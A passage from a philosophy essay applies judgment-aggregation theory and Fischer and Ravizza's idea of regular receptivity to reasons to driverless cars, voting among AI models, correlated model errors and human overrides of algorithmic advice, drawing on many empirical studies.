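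### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting is only one way of combining judgements, and List and Pettit proved that a whole family of other rules fails as well. They assume a group of at least two members and a set of questions that includes two separate propositions, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and its negation. Each member's judgements are complete (for every proposition, the member accepts it or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts). The group's judgements should have these properties too, and the rule that produces them should meet three conditions:

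- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of complete, consistent and deductively closed judgements that the members might hold.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgements, so no member's judgements have special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and it does so in the same way for every proposition.

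No rule can do all of this.

The proof uses the judgements in the table above. Let P be "the object is a person" and Q be "it is in the car's path", so the car should brake exactly when "P and Q" is true. Anonymity and systematicity imply that the group's judgement on a proposition can depend only on how many members accept it. Two components accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q", so the group must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, its judgements are inconsistent. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, but it does not accept P.

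We can extend the proof to a larger odd number of members by adding them in pairs, with one member of each pair accepting both P and Q and the other rejecting both. This keeps the three totals equal. With an even number, we can arrange the judgements so that equally many members accept "P and Q" and its negation. The group must then accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

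The proof doesn't depend on whether the members are people. *Distributed cognition* (List, 2008) applies models of this kind to cognitive processes spread across "multiple agents or devices". But the conditions don't have the same appeal for devices. Anonymity is attractive in a committee because its members are equals, whereas giving a camera less weight than a laser scanner raises no issue of fairness.

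Unequal weights alone do not solve the problem. As List explains in *Group knowledge and group rationality*, Pauly and van Hees showed that a rule that gives up only anonymity must let one fixed member determine every judgement. A car that always followed its camera model would be consistent, but its other components would have no effect on its judgements.

Giving up universal domain works if an odd number of components can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all those that accept it are on one side of all those that reject it. Majority voting then reproduces the judgements of the middle component, which are consistent. Components that differ only in how cautious they are would line up like this. The three in the table don't, because the laser model disagrees with the other two about where the object is, and the operator disagrees with the other two about what it is.

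### What the escapes cost

Most practical ways to avoid the inconsistency give up systematicity. The car's components could vote on the premises, and the car could deduce the conclusion from the results. It would then brake even though two of its three components were against braking. The same procedure would commit the workers' company to a pay sacrifice that all its owners reject.

The result also depends on which propositions count as premises. If the components voted on whether the object is a person and on whether to brake, the car would have to infer that the object was not in its path, even though two components located it there. List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about which propositions should be premises. The choice seems less arbitrary for a car, because what the object is and where it is are its reasons to brake, so it should infer whether to brake from them.

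Alternatively, each component could work out for itself whether to brake, and the car could count only those votes. The car would not brake in this case, and it would have no judgement about what the object was or where it was. The components' majority judgements on those premises would have no effect, so an interviewer could not find out which reasons the system had recognised.

*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes a case where this goes wrong in the other direction. A court must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the defendant's confession was forced. One judge accepts only that the evidence was inadmissible, one accepts only that the confession was forced, and one accepts neither. Two of the three vote for a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground for it. A car that braked in this way would have no system-level reason for braking.

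List also compares the procedures by how often they are right, assuming that members make independent errors and are equally reliable on each premise. Suppose each of the three components is right about each premise 90 per cent of the time. When a person is in the path, each component accepts both premises 81 per cent of the time, and a majority votes to brake in 90.5 per cent of cases. If the components vote on each premise separately, majorities accept both premises in 94.5 per cent of cases, so deciding by premises cuts misses from 9.5 to 5.5 per cent. It also raises needless braking for people who are not in the path from 2.3 to 2.7 per cent. These differences would shrink if the same fog caused errors in all three components at once.

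Engineers could also give components authority over different questions, so that the camera model determines what the object is and the laser model determines where it is. Dietrich and List (2004) identify a problem with such arrangements in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*. Suppose the camera model classifies the object as a person beside the path, and the laser model classifies it as a bag in the path. Each model's output implies that the car should not brake. But the car takes the object's identity from the camera model and its location from the laser model, so it concludes that a person is in its path and brakes, against the unanimous judgement of its components.

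Dietrich and List proved that this conflict is general. If the propositions are sufficiently connected, no rule that accepts every combination of judgements can respect all unanimous judgements, let two members each decide a different proposition, and still guarantee consistency.

The car seems right to brake, although overruling every member of a committee would be alarming. Each component judged against braking only because of its judgement on the question the other specialises in. If neither had judged the other's question, there would have been no unanimous judgement to overrule.

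A more practical drawback of specialisation is that fewer components check each premise. List calculates that if 50 people who are right 60 per cent of the time divide two premises between them, specialising is worthwhile as long as it raises their reliability above about 64 per cent. With only three components, specialists would have to be much better. If each component is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right 97.2 per cent of the time, so a single specialist would have to be right more often than that.

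Finally, a system can leave some questions open. List and Pettit report that with k questions, a group will never contradict itself if it accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept. For the car's three questions the threshold is two-thirds, so all three components would have to agree, and in the table's example all three questions would stay open. Unlike a committee, which can sometimes adjourn, a car keeps moving in the meantime, so leaving the question of braking open amounts to deciding not to brake.

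### A handover that misses the middle

The discursive dilemma involves a contradiction within a single scenario. A handover between components can produce a reversal between scenarios, even if only one component decides in each and there are therefore no conflicting votes.

A hypothetical car scores each hazard from 0 to 1 for how strong a reason it is to brake, and a score of 0.5 or more is a sufficient reason. A person decides when the score is below 0.7, and she recognises danger from 0.5 upwards. The machine decides from 0.7 upwards because it reacts faster, but it recognises danger only from 0.9 upwards because its engineers wanted to avoid needless emergency stops. The table shows what each of them would recognise, and what the car recognises under three combination rules.

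| Hazard score | Person | Machine | Handover at 0.7 | Either can trigger braking | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | No | No | No | No |
| 0.6 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.8 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| 0.95 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The person and the machine are both regular, since each has a single threshold. They differ only in caution, and that kind of difference cannot produce a discursive dilemma in a majority vote. Yet with the handover, the car recognises a hazard of 0.6, misses a more serious one of 0.8 and recognises one of 0.95. This happens even though the handover depends on the danger, not on something irrelevant like lane markings.

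If either component can trigger the brakes, the car recognises everything from 0.5 upwards. If braking requires a yes from both, it recognises everything from 0.9 upwards. Both rules remove the reversal. As a hazard becomes more serious, a component without reversals may switch from no to yes but never from yes to no, and under either rule an extra yes can never turn the system's yes into a no.

In the notation used earlier for reversals, write rᵢ for the answers of component i and f for the combination rule. If no component has a reversal, and f never decreases when one of its inputs increases, then:

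f(r₁(X), ..., rₙ(X)) ≤ f(r₁(Y), ..., rₙ(Y)) whenever X ≤ Y.

A majority vote on whether to brake also satisfies this condition. The handover doesn't, because a more serious hazard can change whose answer counts.

Removing the reversal can make the car more dangerous. If hazards between 0.5 and 1 are evenly spread, the car with the handover recognises 60 per cent of them, but a car that requires both components to agree recognises only 20 per cent. A car that lets either component trigger the brakes recognises all of them, but a false alarm from either one will stop it. That car also relies on the person to catch hazards between 0.7 and 0.9, which the engineers had assigned to the machine because it is faster.

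The engineers could instead keep the handover and change either the score at which it happens or the machine's threshold. Let a be the person's threshold, b the machine's, and t the score at which the machine takes over. A reversal occurs exactly when a < t < b. Raising t to 0.9 or lowering b to 0.7 would remove it. In both cases the car would recognise everything from 0.5 upwards, provided that the person was fast enough to deal with the hazards left to her.

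### Must a system collectivise reason?

Pettit thinks that a group must prevent contradictions among its judgements to be an agent. A group with a purpose has to judge how to pursue it, and its past judgements will eventually bear on a new question. In his example, a political party announces in March that it will not raise taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September a majority may vote to increase other spending too, even if every member's own views are consistent. The party cannot carry out all three policies, and the contradiction would expose it to ridicule. To pursue its purpose, it must make its judgements consistent as a group, even if this means overriding the majority view on some question. Pettit calls this collectivising reason.

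He argues that something counts as having beliefs and intentions only if it revises and acts on them in a reasonably rational way. A group that always follows the current majority cannot be relied on to do this. A group that collectivises reason can, and its judgements may then differ from those of every member, as the workers' case shows. This is a problem for the philosopher Anthony Quinton's view that attributing a belief to a group is only a metaphorical way of attributing it to all or most of its members.

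Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, gives the example of strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. There may be no fact about what they would have done as a group if there had been a life raft, whereas a company has procedures that settle how it would respond in a range of circumstances. If a driver and her car, like the strangers, had no settled way of combining their judgements, many of the interviewer's hypothetical questions might have no answer, leaving him no pattern to judge.

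Pettit suggests that groups achieve consistency through straw votes. The members vote on each question, check the result against their earlier votes and, if there is a contradiction, discuss which vote to give up. This is more flexible than always making new judgements fit old ones. A car that did the latter might label a distant pedestrian as a plastic bag and, to stay consistent, keep driving towards him even as he came into clear view. But a car has no time for discussion, so its engineers would have to decide in advance how it should choose which judgement to give up.

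In *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Townsend (2013) objects that contradictory majorities show a failure of reason only if the group is already a single agent. Suppose a television station asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. Most want the diving, most want to keep *Game of Thrones*, and most want to keep *Mad Men*. Each majority is a different pair of viewers, so the apparent inconsistency is only disagreement. If the same is true of a court, it is hard to see why contradictory majorities should lead the judges to become a single agent.

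Pettit would reply that the judges share a purpose and the viewers don't. Townsend grants that this explains the pressure on the judges, because people can each intend to pursue something together before there is a group with intentions of its own. He adds that if the viewers pooled their money and bought the station, the contradiction would become their problem. A car's components resemble viewers who own the station, because the components' judgements have to control one set of brakes, whether or not the car is an agent.

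Townsend is more doubtful about how a group could respond to the pressure. To collectivise reason, members would have to think and act as parts of a larger reasoner, and he doubts that they can jointly intend to become those parts. It seems the group would already have to exist in order to create itself. Even if this objection holds for committees, it does not apply to a car, because engineers impose the combination rule from outside.

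It may then be unclear whether the reasoning is the car's or the engineers'. Pettit mentions the view that a system has no beliefs of its own if someone has rigged its behaviour in advance. A fixed rule for combining new judgements falls well short of such rigging, because the result still depends on what the components detect.

A system can have regular receptivity without collectivising reason. A car that votes on all three questions but brakes only according to the vote on braking will have no reversals if its components have none, even when majorities accept both premises and reject braking. The contradiction matters when something else uses the premises, such as when the dashboard warns of a person in the path while the car drives on. Conversely, the car with the handover has no contradictions within a scenario, because only one component decides, but its pattern of recognition is irregular.

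### Explaining a failure and making sense of a pattern

The television viewers no longer seem confused once we know who voted for what. Perhaps the car with the handover would also stop seeming strange to an observer who knew its combination rule. He could predict every answer, and he could explain that the car didn't brake at 0.8 because the machine was in charge and its threshold is 0.9.

But he still couldn't say why a hazard of 0.8 would be a weaker reason to brake than a hazard of 0.6, because it isn't weaker. He would understand why the system fails, but the pattern of reasons it recognizes wouldn't make sense to him.

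A single driver with the same pattern might tell the interviewer that she judges moderate hazards carefully, but that a more tolerant habit takes over when they become serious. The interviewer may believe her and understand exactly how she came to hit someone. But her explanation only describes a fault in her judgement and gives no reason to treat the more serious hazard as less urgent. The explanation would be no better if a person made the careful judgements and software made the tolerant ones.

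Learning about the combination rule sometimes reveals a fact that does count for or against braking in the scenario. Suppose the machine can brake only at full force, which might injure the passengers, whereas the person can brake gently. There would then be a stronger reason against braking at 0.8 than at 0.6, and the car might be right not to brake at 0.8. This would not be a reversal, because the reasons against braking would have changed along with the reasons for it.

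A defender of the handover might say that it makes sense even without this difference, because the machine reacts faster, needless emergency stops are dangerous, and almost any division of labour will give odd results in a few cases. These are reasons for adopting the rule, and they might justify it. But someone the car hit at 0.8 could accept all of them and still point out that nothing about his situation made braking less urgent than at 0.6. Similarly, a defendant may have to accept a verdict because the judges reached it by a fair vote, but the fairness of the vote does not make the verdict follow from the court's findings.

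Explaining the failure is still useful because engineers can use the explanation to find what to repair. It may also help the driver compensate, as a crew can allow for a fuel gauge that they know reads too high. If she learns that the machine doesn't respond to hazards between 0.7 and 0.9, and she has the time and the controls to brake for them herself, she and the car together will recognise those hazards. Her knowledge would give the system a new pattern, but the old pattern would still make no sense.

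## Can inconsistent components produce a consistent whole?

Inconsistent components can produce a consistent whole, just as a handover between two consistent components can produce an inconsistent pattern. A vote, for example, may cancel out mistakes that its members make separately. Whether it does depends on how the members are inconsistent and whether they tend to err at the same time.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

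*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) collects evidence that people who mark exams can be inconsistent with themselves, with one another, and in how strict they are. When Messer and colleagues studied 28 people marking with a shared rubric, the markers barely agreed with one another, and individuals were inconsistent even when regrading work they had already marked. In a British clinical exam for doctors, examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results.

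A car's components can be inconsistent in the same ways. Suppose a camera model detects a pedestrian in nine runs out of ten, although nothing relevant changes between runs. A probability, p(X), then has to replace r(X), which gave a yes or no for each scenario X. The rule against reversals naturally becomes a rule that the model should be at least as likely to recognise a stronger reason as a weaker one: if X ≤ Y, then p(X) ≤ p(Y).

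A component can obey this rule and still look irregular in a short test. If it recognises one pedestrian 90 per cent of the time and three pedestrians 95 per cent of the time, a tester who runs each scenario once has a 4.5 per cent chance of seeing it brake for one and not for three. Repeated runs will show that it brakes more often for three. The rule doesn't guarantee much, though, since a component that decided by coin toss would also obey it.

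Components that are each consistent can still disagree about a case. The camera model may always classify a certain object as a person, while the laser model always classifies it as a bag. The system stays regular if a fixed rule resolves the disagreement, such as always using the camera model's output. But if the car uses whichever output arrives first, and that depends on how busy the processor is, the car will respond inconsistently to the object even though both models are consistent.

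Components may also agree about the facts but apply different standards. For example, three remote operators might see the same hazard scores but brake from 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 upwards. If a rota assigns each car to one of them, the fleet may brake for a hazard of 0.45 but not for one of 0.55, depending on who is on duty. If all three vote on every hazard, the fleet consistently brakes from 0.5 upwards, because the majority always agrees with the middle operator.

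A consistent component can pass on another component's inconsistency. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) tested language models as financial advisers, using answers about risk that the same people had given on two occasions. When a client's answer changed, the recommended allocation moved by 10 to 16 points on average. Even a perfectly consistent model could produce this shift, because it received different answers.

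### What a vote can do

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how much a group gains by voting. Suppose three components each judge correctly whether to brake with probability 0.7, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. For an odd number n of components, each right with probability p, the general formula is:

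P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k components out of n. With five components, the result is 83.7 per cent, and it approaches certainty as n grows. But if all the components err in exactly the same scenarios, the majority is right no more than 70 per cent of the time, however many there are.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) proves that, in one standard model of correlated voters, the accuracy of a majority vote falls steadily as correlation rises, from the level for independent voters to the level for identical ones. It also measures trading signals from language models whose errors had a correlation of 0.96. A majority of three was right 59.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 64.9 per cent expected if their errors had been independent.

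Other kinds of dependence can make a majority vote less reliable than perfect correlation would, or more reliable than independence would. Suppose each of the three possible pairs of components errs together in 15 per cent of scenarios, and there are no other errors. Each component is still right 70 per cent of the time, but the majority is right in only 55 per cent of scenarios. If no two components ever err together, the majority is always right. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) found a partial benefit of this kind when it used three classifiers to identify members of the public in recordings of council meetings. All three relied on the same underlying model, but they received different inputs and made complementary errors. Their majority vote was right 87.7 per cent of the time, more often than any of them alone.

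The size of a majority also affects how likely it is to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for this probability once the votes are known. With three independent components, each right 70 per cent of the time, a unanimous vote is right 92.7 per cent of the time, but a two-to-one vote is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single component. A car that records only which side won loses this information.

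### When higher accuracy hides a reversal

Condorcet's calculation assumes the same probability of success in every scenario. Real components fail more often in some scenarios than in others, and a vote among them can then make the system more accurate overall but its receptivity to reasons less regular.

A component might recognise one pedestrian as a reason to brake 80 per cent of the time, but three pedestrians only 30 per cent. If four-fifths of the test scenarios contain one pedestrian and the rest contain three, it is right 70 per cent of the time overall. The table shows what happens when several such components vote, assuming their errors are independent within each scenario.

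| Scenario | Share of tests | One component | Majority of three | Majority of very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian | 80% | 80% | 89.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Three pedestrians | 20% | 30% | 21.6% | Nearly 0% |
| Overall | 100% | 70% | 76% | Nearly 80% |

A majority vote moves each probability further from one half, in whichever direction it already leans. Overall accuracy rises from 70 to 76 per cent, so a manufacturer who published only that figure would be reporting an improvement. But with enough components, a tendency to miss the stronger reason becomes a reversal on practically every run. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a committee grows, its error rate approaches the share of situations in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right, which is 20 per cent here.

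Taking a majority vote can therefore make a system more consistent when its components usually recognise a reason, but it makes the system miss the reason even more often when they usually miss it. Testers need to measure how often the system recognises the reason in each type of scenario, because an average across scenarios doesn't show which of these effects has occurred.

### Programs that failed together

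Engineers applied voting to software long before language models existed. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several teams independently write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The method assumes that the programs will fail independently.

The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor in a simple anti-missile system. The students worked from one carefully checked specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million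 random test cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the least reliable succeeded in about 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, including two tests in which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, joint failures would have occurred in about 126 tests.

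People who work separately on a hard problem often make the same mistakes. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. The students had not copied from one another, since shared failures occurred across the two universities as well as within them. Several students overlooked that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers.

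Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications. They also said that voting could still improve reliability, though by less than if the versions failed independently. N-version programming was expensive, so it was used mostly in safety-critical work. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to experiment with it again now that language models can write many versions cheaply.

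### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Knight and Leveson's question, whether separately built components fail independently, also applies to models that check one another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using more accurate models may therefore reduce the number of errors without making the remaining errors more independent.

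Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent judgement a panel of models contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. If k voters have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth roughly as much as this number of independent ones:

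n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, n is only 2.18. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, whereas Kohli calculates that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. The best single model scored 71.8 per cent, and on two other sets of questions the best single model beat the panel. This comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because nobody knows in advance which model will be best. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong in about 9 per cent of cases, while nine independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

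Asking the same model again helps even less. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) reports 174,384 votes by 28 models on whether to accept claims, solutions and programs. Errors in repeated samples from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. For openly available models from different families, the average was about 0.6. In Li and Hai's mathematical model, such correlation leaves errors that no majority can remove. If each component is right 70 per cent of the time and the correlation is 0.6, their formula implies that an infinitely large committee would be right about 75 per cent of the time, which is less often than three independent components.

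Human judgement seems to be more varied than models' judgement, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models' predictions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reports among human forecasters.

### Easy questions and unreliable answers

Most of the models in these studies are now several generations old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2, on 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four that differ only in details such as names, wording or layout within each family. Each model answered every question six times.

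The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used the six runs to estimate how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times. The same five models would do so 85.8 per cent of the time on average. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

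On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Repeating a question and taking the majority answer could fix many of the failures on questions the model sometimes got right, but none on those it got wrong every time.

The steady failures are more troubling for regular receptivity. When one of the 12 best models made any mistake in a family of four questions, it usually failed just one of them and answered the other three correctly every time. A model that can count the mugs in three pictures, but not in a fourth that is no harder, looks much like the car that brakes for one pedestrian but not for three. An interviewer could accept explanations for some of these failures, much as he accepts fog. For example, in 16 per cent of the failed combinations of model and question, the mistake involved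 an object that was partly hidden or overlapped by another.

About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, mostly misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. Such errors matter in a system that has to detect and classify what is in front of it. But Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so the rates don't show how often models misread ordinary scenes.

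A second model would often repeat the first one's mistake, because failures cluster on the same questions. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and there were few failures on the other three variants. A person's vote might help more, because across 19 types of question, the ones that people found harder tended to be easier for models. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always get right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, where models struggle. The people and the models answered somewhat different sets of questions, so only the order of difficulty is comparable.

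### Verdicts that change with the wording

Recognising a reason also involves weighing it, and models can do this inconsistently too. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models to judge 2,939 everyday conflicts from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They then rewrote each story while keeping the conflict the same. Small edits, such as changing the weather, changed the verdict 7.5 per cent of the time, about as often as the models changed their verdict when given the same story again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed the verdict 24.3 per cent of the time.

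The way of asking had the largest effect on the verdicts. On a sample of 1,200 stories and rewritten versions, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for a verdict followed by an explanation, asked for an explanation followed by a verdict, or simply presented the story. A model gave matching verdicts under all three in only 35.7 per cent of cases. Some of the mismatch comes from sorting free-form advice into fixed categories, on which human annotators often disagreed too. But the two formats that asked for a verdict also agreed in only 67.6 per cent of cases, even though the order of verdict and explanation has no bearing on who deserves blame.

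Point of view is a less clear-cut case. A narrator who plays down the harm may not have cared about it, so a judge could reasonably treat the way a story is told as evidence about the narrator. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva's retellings were meant to keep the moral facts fixed, and a model that changes its verdict on a quarter of them is probably also responding to things that aren't reasons.

These models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old, and newer ones seem steadier when only the wording changes. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), models from five families gave the same verdict on at least nine of the ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios, though ten pairs is a very small sample. On a different test in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people were less consistent than most of the models. They agreed with themselves across paraphrases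 about 85 per cent of the time, while eight of the nine models did so every time.

A system that stays consistent under one kind of change may not do so under another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model whose training rewarded consistent moral argument. The model stayed consistent when its inputs were reordered, but it accepted the user's framing of a situation in 7.5 per cent of cases, up from 5.2 per cent before. In 44 per cent of another set of conflicts, it sided with whoever was telling the story, so each party could have obtained a favourable verdict. Three copies of such a model would probably agree about each telling, so a vote among them would not reveal the problem.

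### When people overrule machines

In many systems, a person has the final say instead of one vote among several. The system's pattern of responses to reasons then depends on when that person accepts the machine's advice, and people differ considerably in this.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. It then recommended release or detention, but judges could override it. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining 10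 per cent did better than the algorithm, so human overrides can improve on it.

Some of the weaker judges' inconsistency came from their reaction to cases in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. After hearing such a case, they became much more likely to detain other defendants who appeared low-risk. This reaction is psychologically understandable, but another person's arrest is no more a reason to detain these defendants than the smell of garlic is a reason to help Edward.

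Doctors also vary in how readily they accept advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians' initial diagnoses conflicted with an AI system's in 499 cases. When they disagreed with the system, professors accepted its diagnosis 65.8 per cent of the time and senior residents 84.0 per cent of the time. Overall, the final diagnosis was right in 95.9 per cent of the cases where clinicians accepted the advice and 31.7 per cent of those where they rejected it.

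Doctors should not always accept an AI's advice. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* examined 86 findings on which most of the radiologists contradicted the AI, and the radiologists were right about 76 of them. Someone who always accepted the AI's advice would be perfectly consistent in both hospitals, but would make the system worse in the second. A person's overrides improve the system only if they respond to signs that the machine is wrong. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a similar result from a field experiment on loans, where human intervention helped only when it was disciplined and based on identifiable signals, not intuition.

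Shared advice might make different people's decisions more alike. It did in the fracture study, where agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 per examination on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues, 2026) reports no such increase. Six radiologists read scans from 100 patients, first alone and then with an AI system, and agreement among them was 0.584 without the system and 0.573 with it. Each radiologist's two readings were almost identical, but the second immediately followed the first, so this is little evidence of how consistent they would be from month to month. The residents changed their scores most often. Radiologists lowered a suspicious score after seeing the advice in 15 cases, 5 of which were clinically significant cancers.

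If each patient sees only one of these doctors, the differences between the doctors become irregularities in the hospital's pattern, just as the remote operators' different thresholds did. Two similar patients may get different decisions because of who was on duty.

### Is a regular output enough?

Suppose a vote does succeed, and a system of unsteady, disagreeing components brakes in an orderly way. One could say that this is enough for a regular pattern. Knight and Leveson took this attitude to failure when they tested whether programs fail independently. They wrote that, from an operational viewpoint, it doesn't matter why programs fail on the same input, only that they do. Fischer and Ravizza's test can seem to support the same attitude to success, since it looks at what a mechanism would recognise in various scenarios and, when applied to a person, doesn't examine the parts of the brain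 separately.

The opposing view is that the components' reasons must fit together too. Imagine a car in which three components vote on whether to brake. One is meant to protect pedestrians, one to prevent dents in the bonnet, and one to avoid claims for damages. On ordinary streets they all vote to brake for a pedestrian, and vote more strongly for three pedestrians than for one. The verdicts are regular, but no two components share a reason. It seems wrong to say that this car recognises danger to pedestrians when two of its three components vote to brake for other reasons.

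A defender of the output view can reasonably reply that the car's output was regular only across the usual scenarios, not across all the relevant ones. If a small child runs out where the manufacturer is unlikely to face a claim, two of the three components may vote against braking, and the car will drive on. Testing enough hypothetical cases will reveal this without examining what each component responds to.

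But no tester can run every case, and knowing the components' reasons helps testers choose which to run. For example, Angelova and colleagues found that strong and weak bail judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on the recorded facts. In a survey, however, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the stronger ones to mental health, substance abuse and money. A tester could vary those factors next. People may not look for such differences while the verdicts seem right. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people examine its reasoning less closely.

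The demand that reasons fit together goes too far if it requires every component to rely on the same evidence, because differences in evidence make the components' errors independent. A camera may detect a person's outline, a laser scanner may detect a solid object at a certain distance, and a driver may notice the way something moves. Each can be wrong when the others are right, so their combined vote is more reliable than that of three identical cameras. All three kinds of evidence still bear on the same reason to brake, which is that somebody is in the car's path.

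The components of the car that protects pedestrians, bonnets and budgets respond to different interests, so their votes will diverge whenever those interests conflict. A shared reason among the components need not be a further condition in addition to regular output. If a system would give orderly verdicts in every relevant scenario, including the unusual ones, the output view seems right to call its pattern regular. But when testers have seen only a small part of the pattern, a shared reason is their best ground for expecting the rest to be similar, and a much better one than a record of correct votes.

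## Does one blind component break the pattern?

A driverless taxi's camera model might recognise pedestrians at any hour and wheelchair users by day, but never wheelchair users at night. A vote among copies of the model would not help, because they would all miss the same people. Philosophers disagree about a person with a similar gap, and their disagreement bears on whether the taxi as a whole can still have a regular pattern of receptivity to reasons.

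### The man who cannot recognise your pain

In an example from Todd and Tognazzini, Tony slaps you across the face. He cannot recognise your pain as a reason not to slap you, and there is no possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates and he does recognise it. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them. He slaps you only to amuse a friend. His motive matters because some people think a vicious motive is enough to make someone responsible, even if he could not see the reasons against what he did.

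Todd and Tognazzini judge that Tony is not responsible for slapping you. Yet he seems to have guidance control. He recognises nearly every reason that other people recognise, and Fischer and Ravizza do not require perfect regularity. He has to react to a reason in only one scenario, and he would refrain from slapping Jessica because it would hurt her.

Fischer and Ravizza could reply that Tony's pattern isn't understandable, so he lacks guidance control. But regular receptivity belongs to the mechanism, and Tony acts from the same mechanism whomever he slaps. The theory would then wrongly excuse him for slapping anyone else, including Jessica, whom he knows he is hurting. If his pattern is understandable, the theory instead wrongly holds him responsible for slapping you.

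The argument depends on Tony being literally unable to see your pain as a reason. He looks rather like a bigot whose prejudice covers one person, and someone who suspects that he could see it as a reason if he tried will not want to excuse him.

### Three repairs

Fischer and Ravizza's view allows for Tony because they think that anyone who can react to one reason can react to every reason, but do not think the same about recognising reasons. If they extended the claim to receptivity, so that anyone who can recognise one reason can recognise every reason, Tony would be impossible. Todd and Tognazzini object that commentators already dislike the claim about reactivity, and that it seems perfectly possible to be blind to some reasons but not others. The extended claim would also make the shoplifter who responds only to *Ham on Rye* again count as receptive enough.

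A weaker claim is that receptivity is uniform within each type of reason. Suppose a friend admits he shouldn't have broken a promise to Jim, then breaks one to Jill and says he can't see what was wrong with it. We would think that he does see it and is being obstinate, or that he never saw it in Jim's case. Todd and Tognazzini find this claim attractive, but Randolph Clarke pointed out to them that a similar problem remains. We can imagine a Tony who can't recognise pain as a reason but recognises every other type. If pain is the only reason against what he does, he can't recognise it, yet his general pattern of receptivity still looks regular enough.

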